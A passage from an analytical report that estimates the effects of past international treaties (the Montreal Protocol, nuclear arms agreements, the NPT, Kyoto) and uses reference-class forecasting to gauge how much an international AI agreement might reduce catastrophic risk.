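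Multiplying probabilities can easily produce gaps this large. An analyst who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets a total of 1 in 100,000, while one who gives each step a 1% chance gets 1 in 10 billion. The two could still agree that a treaty would halve the chance of one step and therefore halve the total. Estimates of relative risk reduction may thus be more useful than estimates of the risk itself, though calculating lives saved still requires both.

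Kwong and colleagues also calculated which step would be most useful to prevent. On average, it was one of the last three, which run from an alert to regional nuclear use, then to American use, then to an attack on the United States. Most participants struggled to think of a practical way to prevent those steps. Early alerts were a more promising target. Based on the participants' estimates, if an adversary readied its nuclear forces, there was a 40–45% chance that it would do so before another 100 people had died. A government that expects its missiles to survive an attack has less reason to put them on alert early, so limits on first-strike weapons could help here.

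Participants in all three workshops proposed hotlines and similar tools, but they mostly recommended what they would have recommended before the exercise, regardless of their own probability estimates. This makes it harder to conclude that crisis communications were popular in either study because of such estimates.

### Forecasts that depended on New START

Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States by 2035, depending on whether the New START treaty is renewed or replaced. In *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced* (2021), 27 forecasters put the chance at 3% in November 2025. In *Conditional on New START being renewed or replaced*, 15 forecasters put it at 3.6% in December 2024.

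Taken literally, the forecasts imply that the treaty would make war slightly more likely, but their dates and forecasters differ. The first forecast had been 4.8% on Metaculus two months earlier, in September 2025, and then moved by three times the gap between the two questions. Even perfect forecasts wouldn't isolate the treaty's effect, because a world in which Washington and Moscow renew a treaty differs in other ways from one in which they don't.

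The condition in the first question was met in February 2026, so events can now test that forecast but not the other. The method also handles small risks poorly. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* describes a 2022 exercise on the war in Ukraine in which professional Metaculus forecasters had to answer nearly every question with a number between 1% and 99%, although many thought the true probability was below 1%. On that scale, forecasters could not record the effect of a treaty that cut a risk from 0.8% to 0.4%.

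### Fault trees

Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear power stations, where serious accidents are too rare to count. They often use a fault tree, which starts from the disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. An "OR" gate means any one of several causes is enough, and an "AND" gate means all must occur together.

The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sketches a fault tree in which nuclear-armed hypersonic weapons could be used through error, miscalculation or intent. A technical error requires both a false alarm and a failure to recognise it as false. Miscalculation requires high tension, a false belief that an attack is coming, and a failure to correct that belief.

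The article gives no probabilities, but invented ones show how such a tree could value a treaty. Suppose tension is high in 10% of years, a false belief arises in 5% of those years, and nobody corrects it in time in 20% of those cases:

10% × 5% × 20% = 0.1% a year

Suppose also that technical error adds 0.05% and intentional use adds 0.25%, and that a treaty then provides for inspections, which halve the chance of a false belief, and a hotline, which halves the chance of failing to correct one.

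| Route | Yearly risk without the treaty | Yearly risk with the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical error | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Miscalculation | 0.10% | 0.025% |
| Intentional use | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| **Total** | **0.40%** | **0.325%** |

The treaty cuts the danger from miscalculation by three-quarters but the total by only 19%. If intentional use added only 0.05%, it would cut the total by 38%. Much of the disagreement about treaties is over how much of the total danger comes from miscalculation. Survey participants who expected little from failsafe reviews or a communications network often said that the main danger is a leader who deliberately uses nuclear weapons.

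The Bulletin article reports that formal risk assessments are "generally not performed" for arms control and that most judgements rely on intuition and experience. A mathematical fault tree that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built for false alarms between the United States and Russia is an exception. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, and Vinton Cerf, an internet pioneer, argue that the consequences of nuclear war are so plainly unacceptable that governments should act urgently to make it less likely, without first working out the odds.

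Hellman and Cerf are right that a government doesn't need a probability to justify a hotline, which costs very little. Their argument is less helpful when two measures compete for money or political effort, or when people disagree about whether a measure makes war more or less likely. Intuition is a weak guide in these cases, since people tend to overweight recent events and may miss dangers that grow slowly. With a fault tree, two opponents can at least see which assumption they disagree about, even if neither can prove the other wrong.

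### A rough range for the past treaties

An analyst has to use these opinions about the future to estimate the effect of the treaties from SALT to New START. The two medians for a New START successor are relative risk reductions of 5% and 20%. Suppose the earlier treaties reduced the risk by a percentage in that range in each of the 54 years from 1972 to 2026, and that a war would kill 10 million people. A starting risk of 0.05% a year and a reduction of 5% then give about 13,500 expected deaths avoided, while a starting risk of 1% a year and a reduction of 20% give about 1.1 million.

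Even the low figure comes to 250 expected deaths a year, a loss of $1.25 billion if each death is valued at $5 million. In 1991 the United States expected to spend about $200 million a year on monitoring and compliance for all its arms control agreements. So if the treaties noticeably lowered the risk of war, they were probably worth what they cost to run.

This calculation is weakest in its assumption that arms control treaties lowered the probability of nuclear war. A treaty that raised the risk by 5% would do as much harm as the calculation counts in benefits, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't rule that out. The arguments for a reduction seem better, because inspections and limits on first-strike weapons act on recognisable causes of war, while there is little evidence that treaties bred complacency, and much of the arms competition they didn't cover would have happened anyway.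 These arguments support a modest reduction in risk, but claims that arms control prevented a nuclear war have no comparable support.

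## How the famous cases compare with treaties in general

The estimates for the Montreal Protocol and the nuclear treaties measure such different things that nobody can sensibly rank them. The table gives the main figure for each case.

| Case | Outcome measured | No-treaty scenario | Effect size | Evidence | Costs counted | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, health | US skin cancers among people born 1890–2100 | Emissions rise until 2100 | 443m fewer, 104m of them by 2100 | Model linking ozone, radiation and disease | None | Assumes nobody acts as the ozone layer collapses |
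| Montreal Protocol, other damage | World fisheries, farming and materials, 1987–2060 | Consumption keeps growing | $459bn | US damage estimates scaled up to the world | $235bn | The fisheries figure is a maximum |
| Montreal Protocol, climate | Greenhouse gas emissions in 2010 | Emissions grow 2–3% a year | 9.7–12.5 Gt CO2e avoided | Emission records and a projection | None | How much ozone loss cools the climate |
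| Multilateral Fund | Chemicals phased out | None | 510,094 ODP tonnes | Project accounts | $4.49bn | Some firms would have switched anyway |
| ABM Treaty | US missile defence spending | Safeguard built as planned | $22bn saved | Planned and actual budgets | None | Congress would probably have stopped building |
| SALT II | US strategic spending over ten years | Soviet build-up that the US matches | $30bn saved | An official's claim | None | No build-up followed when the limits lapsed |
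| START | Yearly US nuclear spending | Pentagon plan of 1990 or of 1991 | About $7bn or $0.1bn saved | Budget office costings | Monitoring, in the lower figure | Other reasons for the cuts |
| New START | One-time cost of larger US forces | Anything from no change to 6,000 warheads | $0–439bn | Budget office costings | None | No probabilities |
| NPT | Chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year | Similar non-members | 1.14% instead of 6.65% | Matched comparison, 1970–2000 | None | Governments hide their intentions |
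| SALT to New START, war risk | Expected deaths, 1972–2026 | Yearly risk of 0.05–1% | 13,500 to 1.1m avoided | Opinions about a future treaty | None | The treaties may not have lowered the risk |

### Differences in the treaties and in the measuring

Much of the contrast comes from differences in measurement. EPA counted effects over the full lifetimes of people born as late as 2100, while the budget office counted savings from START over 15 years. The budget office could also use weapons plans that the Pentagon had already written and priced. EPA had no such plan to use for its no-treaty scenario, because no government ever planned to let CFC emissions grow for a century.

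The rows on weapons spending measure a side effect of the arms treaties, since governments did not sign SALT or START mainly to save money. EPA, by contrast, counted the harm that governments signed the Montreal Protocol to prevent. The only evidence on the arms treaties' main purpose comes from survey answers about a hypothetical successor treaty.

Membership also limits which methods analysts can use. Of these treaties, only the NPT has non-members that they can usefully compare with members. START, for example, had two parties, and no third country had a similar arsenal.

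One difference does seem to lie in the treaties themselves. If the alternative to the Montreal Protocol was the same agreement twenty years later, rather than no agreement, the Canadian estimate of deaths avoided falls to between a fifth and three-fifths of its original size. Measuring START against the Pentagon's plan of September 1991 instead of January 1990 reduces the saving to between 1% and 2%. A sceptical no-treaty scenario therefore reduces the Protocol's estimated effect much less, although twenty years is a generous guess at how long governments would have waited.

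The Protocol's effect is also harder to reverse. A factory that has paid for new equipment has little reason to go back to CFCs, while the United States could load stored warheads onto existing missiles for about $100 million.

### The largest pooled study

The treaties that people write about are not representative of treaties in general. The broadest attempt at a better sample is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published in 2022 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They looked for every quantitative study of the impact of a treaty with more than two member countries, and kept 224 studies from about 24,000 records. Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties, reported their results in enough detail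 to pool.

The studies measured outcomes ranging from child labour to trade flows, so the researchers converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic. This is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate). By convention, a value above about 2 is considered statistically significant.

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the pooled effect was not significant. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did well even on social outcomes, as studies linked it to less child labour and easier migration to new member countries. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had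 the worst results, including more child labour.

The researchers also compared four ways of holding governments to account. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, did better than those without. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

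Treaties negotiated in smaller forums seemed to have more effect, perhaps because negotiators in a large forum have to weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its later entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations themselves may change what governments do, through public attention and contact between officials. But governments may also sign treaties when they are already changing their behavior, which would produce the same pattern.

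### What the pooled result can support

A Z-statistic measures how clearly a study detected an effect, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect was. Suppose one treaty is estimated to cut emissions by 4%, with a standard error of 1 percentage point, and another by 30%, with a standard error of 20 points. The first has a Z-statistic of 4 and the second only 1.5, although the second treaty may have done far more good.

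For this reason the study cannot support one of Poirier and Hoffman's recommendations. They write that treaties outside trade and finance that lack enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". This claim compares costs with benefits, and they measured neither. The NPT's inspections would cover their cost if they lowered the yearly chance of an attack on one city by about 1 in 3,000, and no regression could detect a reduction that small.

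The title of their summary is also too strong. The average can be near zero even if some treaties work, and Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties either failed or have not been studied rigorously enough.

Research on air pollution in Europe shows how much a better study can change the estimated effect of a treaty. Three protocols limited sulphur dioxide (Helsinki, 1985), nitrogen oxides (Sofia, 1988) and volatile organic compounds (Geneva, 1991). Isaksen (2018) lists several studies that found no effect of the Helsinki protocol, and argues that such studies tended to underestimate its effect. Nobody seems to have tested the Geneva protocol before Isaksen, who found that after ten years emissions were 20% lower in ratifying countries than in a comparison group. These protocols had no strong means of enforcement, so strong enforcement can't be necessary for every environmental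 treaty to work.

Other errors make treaties look better than they are. Chilton and Posner (2018) warn about long-term trends in *Treaties and Human Rights*. If a country's human rights score rises by one point every decade for unrelated reasons, and the country ratifies a treaty in 1990, comparing 1985 with 2005 would wrongly credit the treaty with a two-point improvement.

Researchers have long disputed the selection effect in a finance treaty. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted the International Monetary Fund's rule against restricting foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the rule had mainly screened out governments that would have broken it. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, and that selection explained little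 of the gap between the two sets of estimates. They are right that a treaty can do both, but that doesn't show how much of the compliance each process explains. The same question applies to the favourable results for trade and finance treaties as to any others.

Selection might even explain the apparent harm from the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. If so, members could have worse records than non-members even if the treaty made none of them worse. Results for this convention also depend on the method and the outcome. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, mentions earlier work by Simmons that found a weak improvement in measles vaccination and no significant change for another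 common vaccine.

The finding on enforcement also calls for caution. If none of the four mechanisms had any effect, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance (1 – 0.95^4) that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level. In the researchers' favour, they planned the test for enforcement in advance and listed it in their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

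Governments also choose which treaties include enforcement. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* quotes Tora Skodvin and Jon Hovi, who think the United States is most likely to support enforcement that would change other countries' behaviour a lot and its own very little. Treaties with enforcement may therefore be ones that powerful members expected to find easy to comply with. Adding penalties to a harder treaty might only persuade its members to weaken the obligations.

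### Which treaties researchers study

The pooled study covers 53 of the more than 250,000 international treaties, or about 0.02%. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* wrongly describes it as covering all 250,000. About 3,600 agreements concern the environment, according to Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute.

The 53 are not a random selection either. A statistical study needs many member countries that joined at different times, and an outcome recorded every year. Human rights and trade treaties fit these requirements well. The study's rules excluded SALT, the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, START and New START because each was essentially an agreement between two sides. The usual valuations of the Montreal Protocol would not fit either, because they compare projections and give no standard error for calculating a Z-statistic. Of the famous cases, only the NPT has many suitable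 studies.

The pooled study therefore provides little direct evidence about the other famous cases, and it may also be a poor guide to ordinary treaties. Researchers prefer to test treaties whose effect people dispute, so they leave out those that clearly work, such as the postal conventions. This makes treaties in general look less effective than they are. Few researchers study agreements that everyone has forgotten, which has the opposite effect.

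Starting from a complete list avoids part of this problem. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for ambitious, specific targets that had no legal force. It found them in eight groups of treaties, but they could have influenced policy in only two, those on acid rain in Europe and, again, the ozone layer. Even there, the targets mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act. The study leaves out binding limits, which accounted for most of the Montreal Protocol's effect.

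### Why ozone was a favourable problem

The economist Scott Barrett has explained why the Montreal Protocol is exceptional. *Environment and Statecraft* (Barrett 2005) starts from the premise that a few environmental treaties succeed while most hardly change what states do. No world government can force a state to join a treaty or obey it, so the treaty has to make joining and obeying worthwhile.

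Ozone loss was an easier problem for a treaty to solve than most. It would have harmed every country, whereas gradual climate change creates winners as well as losers, as Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*. The damage was large compared with the price of substitutes. A fairly small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were also in the best position to sell the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market when it closed the old one.

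The United States, the largest producer, also had strong reasons of its own to act. Birdal, in *Political Economy of Environmental Protection*, calls it a "privileged actor", a term from the economist Mancur Olson's theory of groups for a member that gains so much from a shared good that it will pay for it alone. In a 1997 article that Sunstein cites, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country considers only its own benefit, and suggested that the Protocol was largely symbolic.

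That may be a fair description of the first few years in rich countries. It is much less accurate for the later years, when the parties agreed on a complete phase-out and developing countries had to make cuts too.

Barrett thinks the treaty's design also made a huge difference, and that the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The most important part of the design was a ban on trade with non-members in CFCs and in products containing them. Suppose a country would have to spend $30 million a year to give up CFCs, but earns $100 million a year by exporting refrigerators that contain them. The ban could give that country a reason to join, because staying out would put those exports at risk.

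| Share of its exports that go to treaty members | Yearly loss from staying out | Yearly cost of joining | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10m | $30m | Stay out |
| 30% | $30m | $30m | Either |
| 60% | $60m | $30m | Join |

Each country that joins increases members' share of the export market for countries still outside. Once that share passes a threshold, 30% in this case, even a government that doesn't care about ozone has a reason to join.

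A threat like this works only if others believe it. Trade sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, so those countries are tempted to drop them. Here the members had reason to go through with the ban, because without it CFC production could have moved to non-members, and the members would have lost business with no benefit to the ozone layer. According to Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009), the restrictions never had to be imposed. The Multilateral Fund made the restrictions easier to defend, since poorer countries could join without bearing the whole cost themselves.

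The treaty also limits consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't meet its target by closing a factory and buying the same chemical abroad. Its cuts are permanent, which gave companies a reason to invest in substitutes.

It is hard to tell how much of the Montreal Protocol's success came from good design and how much from a favourable problem. HFCs come close to a test because two treaties have covered them. The Kyoto Protocol grouped them with carbon dioxide and other gases, and Barrett judged in 2009 that it had limited them very little, if at all. He proposed moving them to the Montreal Protocol or a similar new treaty. Governments added them to the Montreal Protocol in Kigali in 2016, and world production peaked in 2023. This supports Barrett's view of the design, but not conclusively, since better substitutes had appeared by then and the first Kigali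 limits may have been loose.

### Why the arms treaties worked differently

A country that gave up CFCs prevented some skin cancers among its own people even if no other country did the same. Scrapping missiles unilaterally saved the cost of running them, but it might also have made the country easier to attack. Almost all of the $30 billion saving claimed for SALT II, for example, depended on what the Soviet Union would do.

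This dependence makes a two-sided treaty fairly easy to enforce, as long as each side can see what the other is doing. If one government exceeds a limit, the other can exceed it too, without asking a court or persuading a hundred other members. Barrett makes a similar distinction between trade, which takes place between pairs of countries, and the climate, which everyone shares. In 2002 the United States raised tariffs on steel, and it later lost a case over them at the World Trade Organization. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before they took effect. Such retaliation may be why trade treaties do well in the pooled study whether or not they contain enforcement clauses.

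But retaliation can end an arms treaty. A trade ban on a country outside the Montreal Protocol leaves the Protocol in force, whereas a government that responds to a violation of a missile limit by building its own missiles abandons the limit too. The INF Treaty ended this way in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

The contrast has limits. By January 1992 the American government saw little danger in cutting weapons without a treaty, and in this respect the end of the Cold War resembles the ozone case as Sunstein describes it.

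### Kyoto and the Biological Weapons Convention

Barrett argues that a climate treaty must attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts, all at once, and that the Kyoto Protocol did none of these. The United States never ratified it. China and India joined, but the treaty did not limit their emissions. Russia could emit as much as in 1990. Its emissions had already fallen 29% below that level by 2005, so it joined with a large surplus of permits to sell.

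Canada accepted a real limit under Kyoto, 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 its emissions were 25% above the 1990 level. Under Kyoto's rules, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the period after 2012. But the limit for that period needed the country's consent, so the country could ask for a looser one or refuse to take part. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty.

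Kyoto still seems to have had some effect. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that it reduced emissions by about 7% within the countries it bound. Nada Maamoun reached a similar figure in 2019 with a different method. However, Aichele and Felbermayr found no reduction once they counted the emissions from making the goods these countries imported. If they are right, the treaty mostly moved emissions abroad. The Montreal Protocol's limits on consumption help it avoid this problem.

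The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. Its two most important early members show how hard it is to attribute outcomes to the treaty. The United States had already renounced these weapons in 1969, so the treaty did not cause that decision. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded a secret programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

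The United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention could already serve as a legal basis for screening synthetic DNA orders, but that governments would probably struggle to agree on any new obligation.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the Biological Weapons Convention's effect. The method used for the NPT would be even less reliable here, because a laboratory is easier to hide than a reactor. No government today admits to having biological weapons. The convention may have helped make them shameful, but many armies had also doubted they would be much use.

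## Using past treaties to estimate the effect of an AI agreement

Governments have not yet agreed to limit the development of advanced AI, so any estimate of such an agreement's effect has to be made in advance. The obvious starting point is the record of similar agreements. Forecasters can use this record through a formal method called reference-class forecasting, in which they base a first estimate for a new case on a set of past cases (the reference class).

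### How the method works

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a paper for the US Defense Department's research agency, set out the method. The two psychologists had found that experts tend to build a forecast from the details of the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. Slightly simplified, their correction has four steps, which they illustrated with a publisher forecasting the sales of a new book:

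1. Choose a class of past cases, such as other books on the same topic.
2. Read off how those cases turned out. Suppose they sold 4,000 copies on average.
3. Adjust for the special features of the new case, but only as far as such judgements have proved reliable. An editor expects this book to sell 12,000 copies, and can say correctly which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. That gives an accuracy score of 2 × 0.8 – 1 = 0.6, on a scale where guessing scores 0, and a forecast of 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 – 4,000) = 8,800.
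4. Widen the range around the forecast. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, the answer typically fell outside more than 25% of the time.

For the last step, Kahneman and Tversky start from the range for the whole class and narrow it only slightly. If the correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.4, the range for the new case should still be 92% as wide as the range for the class.

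*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes how reference-class forecasting entered public planning. Rail projects had cost on average 45% more than forecast and attracted 51% fewer passengers, and the forecasts were not improving. In 2004 the British transport ministry and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects. The paper also retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum. The team members guessed that they would need 18 to 30 months. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

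A known weakness of the method is that the choice of class can determine the result. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable results, but accuracy depended heavily on choosing the class well. A narrow class has too few cases for a reliable estimate, but broadening it brings in cases that have little in common. One of the studies they reviewed found that the method outperformed the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. For fusion power plants, which nobody has built, some researchers recommend using other projects of similar novelty and complexity.

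### Choosing a class for AI

Writers on AI have chosen very different precedents. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says the strongest are the NPT and the treaty banning chemical weapons, both of which have inspectors. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* draws on the climate treaties instead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys eight cases and suggests that START, with its detailed limits and inspections, is perhaps the closest. The main result reported for the Montreal Protocol is a 98% fall in production of ozone-depleting substances, cited in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Swiss science-policy foundation.

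A forecaster who took the best-known result for each class would start from one of these figures:

| Reference class | Headline result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral treaties outside trade and finance | No significant effect | Many different outcomes |
| Kyoto Protocol | 0–7% reduction | Emissions of the countries it bound |
| A successor to New START | 5–20% reduction | Risk of a nuclear war that kills over 10 million people |
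| NPT | 83% reduction | Chance that a country pursues nuclear weapons |
| Montreal Protocol | 98% reduction | Production of ozone-depleting substances |

Suppose a forecaster judges that an AI agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 50%, and that such judgements about treaties have a correlation of 0.3 with the truth. The correlation is a guess, because nobody has scored these judgements. Under Kahneman and Tversky's rule, a class average of zero gives a forecast of 15%, an average of 10% gives 22%, and the NPT's 83% gives 73%. These forecasts differ only because the class averages do; the forecaster's knowledge of AI is the same in each. Using that knowledge also makes the forecast's range only 5% narrower than the range for the class.

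The figures in the table also measure different things. Only the figure for New START's successor is a reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, and it comes from a survey of opinion. The Montreal figure is only a before-and-after comparison. Even if the NPT cut the pursuit of nuclear weapons by 83%, it may have cut the risk of nuclear war by much less, because most of that risk may come from countries that already had the weapons.

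Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the unit when cases look too different to compare. For instance, a bridge and a computer system can be compared by their percentage cost overruns, even though their costs have little in common. Treaties on missiles and on AI can similarly be compared by relative risk reduction, but almost no past treaty has a reliable figure for it.

All these classes of treaties also leave out negotiations that failed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call arms control the exception rather than the rule, since states usually compete in military technology without limits. An average over signed treaties can help estimate what an AI agreement would do once in force, but it would greatly overstate the expected effect of starting negotiations.

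### What researchers have taken from the nuclear and ozone cases

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. The first two are that shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents caused by the system's own complexity, so promises to keep a human in control offer little protection. Scharre and Lamberth studied a much longer history of attempts to limit weapons and concluded that success depends above all on how useful the weapon is to armies, but also on whether the rule is clear, whether states can check compliance and how many states have to agree. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses might work.

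The most encouraging findings concern verification. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied the systems used to verify non-proliferation treaties, American-Russian weapons limits and nuclear test bans. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, though weaker early versions had missed serious violations. Baker concluded that verifying rules on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips would pose no worse foreseeable difficulties than those negotiators overcame for nuclear weapons, when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. This conclusion assumes enough preparation, including a way to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets.

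That record is short. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating against the strongest systems. If there were three, a system that catches only half of all cheats would still have had a one-in-eight chance of catching all three. The count would also exclude any cheating that went undetected.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful. It points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, and that AI has no comparable test for harm that has not happened yet. Baker's proposal partly avoids this problem, because inspectors would count chips without predicting what a model will do. START's inspectors likewise counted warheads without judging whether anyone meant to use them. But chip counts are a poorer guide to danger than warhead counts. Finke notes that AI would still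 advance under a cap on computing power, because developers would keep finding better algorithms and training data.

The ozone precedent gets less attention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available alternatives and money for countries that would otherwise lose out. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more kinds of actors and gives competitors an immediate advantage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws a lesson from the climate regime, that rules should follow the science as it changes. The Montreal Protocol is a better example, since later amendments account for about half of its estimated health benefits.

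Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. These works used it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what fails, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, is an example of the last use. Hatz argues that these uses are valuable even though the technologies differ. That seems right, but none of them involves estimating how large a treaty's effect would be. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, observes that nuclear analogies have returned for AI just as several nuclear treaties have collapsed.

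There appears to be no published estimate, based on past treaties or otherwise, of how far an AI treaty would reduce catastrophic AI risk. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) announced a project to forecast whether confidence-building measures between nuclear powers would succeed, but the project's first set of forecasts covers other events, such as Chinese military action or the use of neural networks in nuclear command systems. The closest estimate comes from the 2024 nuclear survey's question on AI in those systems, for which experts estimated a 20% reduction in the risk of nuclear war and superforecasters estimated 7%. These figures cover no other danger from AI.

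### A worked example

The outcome considered here is an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. We assume its probability without an agreement is either 1% or 10%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of such an event at about 2%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. We measure the agreement's effect as a relative risk reduction, which already allows for cheating, missing members and anything else that might weaken an agreement in force.

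| Relative risk reduction | Absolute reduction if the risk is 1% | Absolute reduction if the risk is 10% | Past evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | No significant pooled effect for most kinds of treaty; no Soviet build-up after the SALT II limits lapsed |
| 10% | 0.1 points | 1 point | Superforecasters' 9% for limits like those in the INF Treaty; Kyoto's 7% cut in emissions |
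| 25% | 0.25 points | 2.5 points | Nuclear experts' 25% for a crisis communications network; 20% lower emissions under a European air pollution protocol |
| 50% | 0.5 points | 5 points | Nuclear experts' 50% for six policies together; the NPT's 83%, marked down for selection |

The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. To reach 50%, a forecaster has to rely on either an opinion about a package of six policies or a statistical result that the selection effect has probably inflated. The top row is also uncertain, because the pooled study could have missed real effects.

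If an agreement reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe at all, the size of the absolute reduction depends most on the starting probability. Raising the starting probability from 1% to 10% multiplies the absolute reduction by ten, whereas raising the relative reduction from 10% to 50% multiplies it by five. Past treaties provide evidence only about the relative reduction, not about the starting probability. The relative reduction matters most when it might be zero, because the absolute reduction would then be zero at any starting probability.

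*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not use such starting probabilities. If that is right, an analyst has only the relative reduction in risk, which is enough to compare two agreements aimed at the same danger but not to show whether either is worth its cost.

The estimate also depends on which agreement governments sign. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network of national safety institutes would audit AI developers and could order a pause. According to the announcement of the proposal, *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the treaty addresses the loss of human control over AI but not slower social dangers. If loss of control made up half of the total risk, a treaty that halved that risk would reduce the total by only 25%. Scher (2025), in *What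 Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a much stricter agreement, under which an international body would enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research.

### How AI differs from the past cases

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Instruments measure ozone and chlorine | Known destruction, unknown probability | Tests of some dangerous abilities, but no agreed measure of the overall risk |
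| Substitutes | Available, often cheap | Alliances and conventional forces | Narrower or safer systems, which may be less useful |
| Main producers | A fairly small number of chemical companies | Two superpowers, later nine countries | A few leading companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| Detectability | Traces in the air | Missile silos, reactors and test explosions | Chips and large data centres; software is easy to copy |
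| Pace of change | Decades | Years | Months |
| Benefits forgone | Small | Mainly military | Possibly very large |

An AI agreement is more feasible because only a few companies train the most capable models, and Hatz cites research showing that the supply of advanced chips is concentrated too. Governments could control chips somewhat as they control uranium, but chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. Anyone who obtains a finished model can also copy it, which a country can't do with a stockpile of plutonium.

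An AI agreement would have much less time to catch violations than the Montreal Protocol did. Finke contrasts the exponential progress of AI with the slow, roughly linear loss of ozone, although in the "world avoided" simulation the loss sped up after decades. Finke puts the United States' lead over China in AI at only about seven months, and the fastest builders have completed a large data centre in about four. Scientists took around five years to notice the illegal CFC-11 from China. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, but an AI agreement that missed a violation for five years would probably have failed.

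Speed also affects whether research or limits come first. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to studying the ozone layer, and they agreed on limits two years later in Montreal. For AI, Finke recommends imposing limits from the beginning and giving a new organisation five years to work out when it would be safe to relax them. None of the treaties in Finke's survey sets conditions for ending its limits once it has achieved its purpose, so they offer no evidence on how well this would work.

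The largest difference may be the cost of restraint. Even at the Canadian study's $235 billion, the Montreal Protocol was cheap for a global agreement, and arms inspections cost far less, so a small effect could justify either. Suppose that an AI agreement held back useful technology and so cost the world 1% of its output for ten years. At $100 trillion of output a year, that comes to $10 trillion. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be a loss of $4,000 trillion at $5 million per death. The reduction needed to break even, before discounting, is

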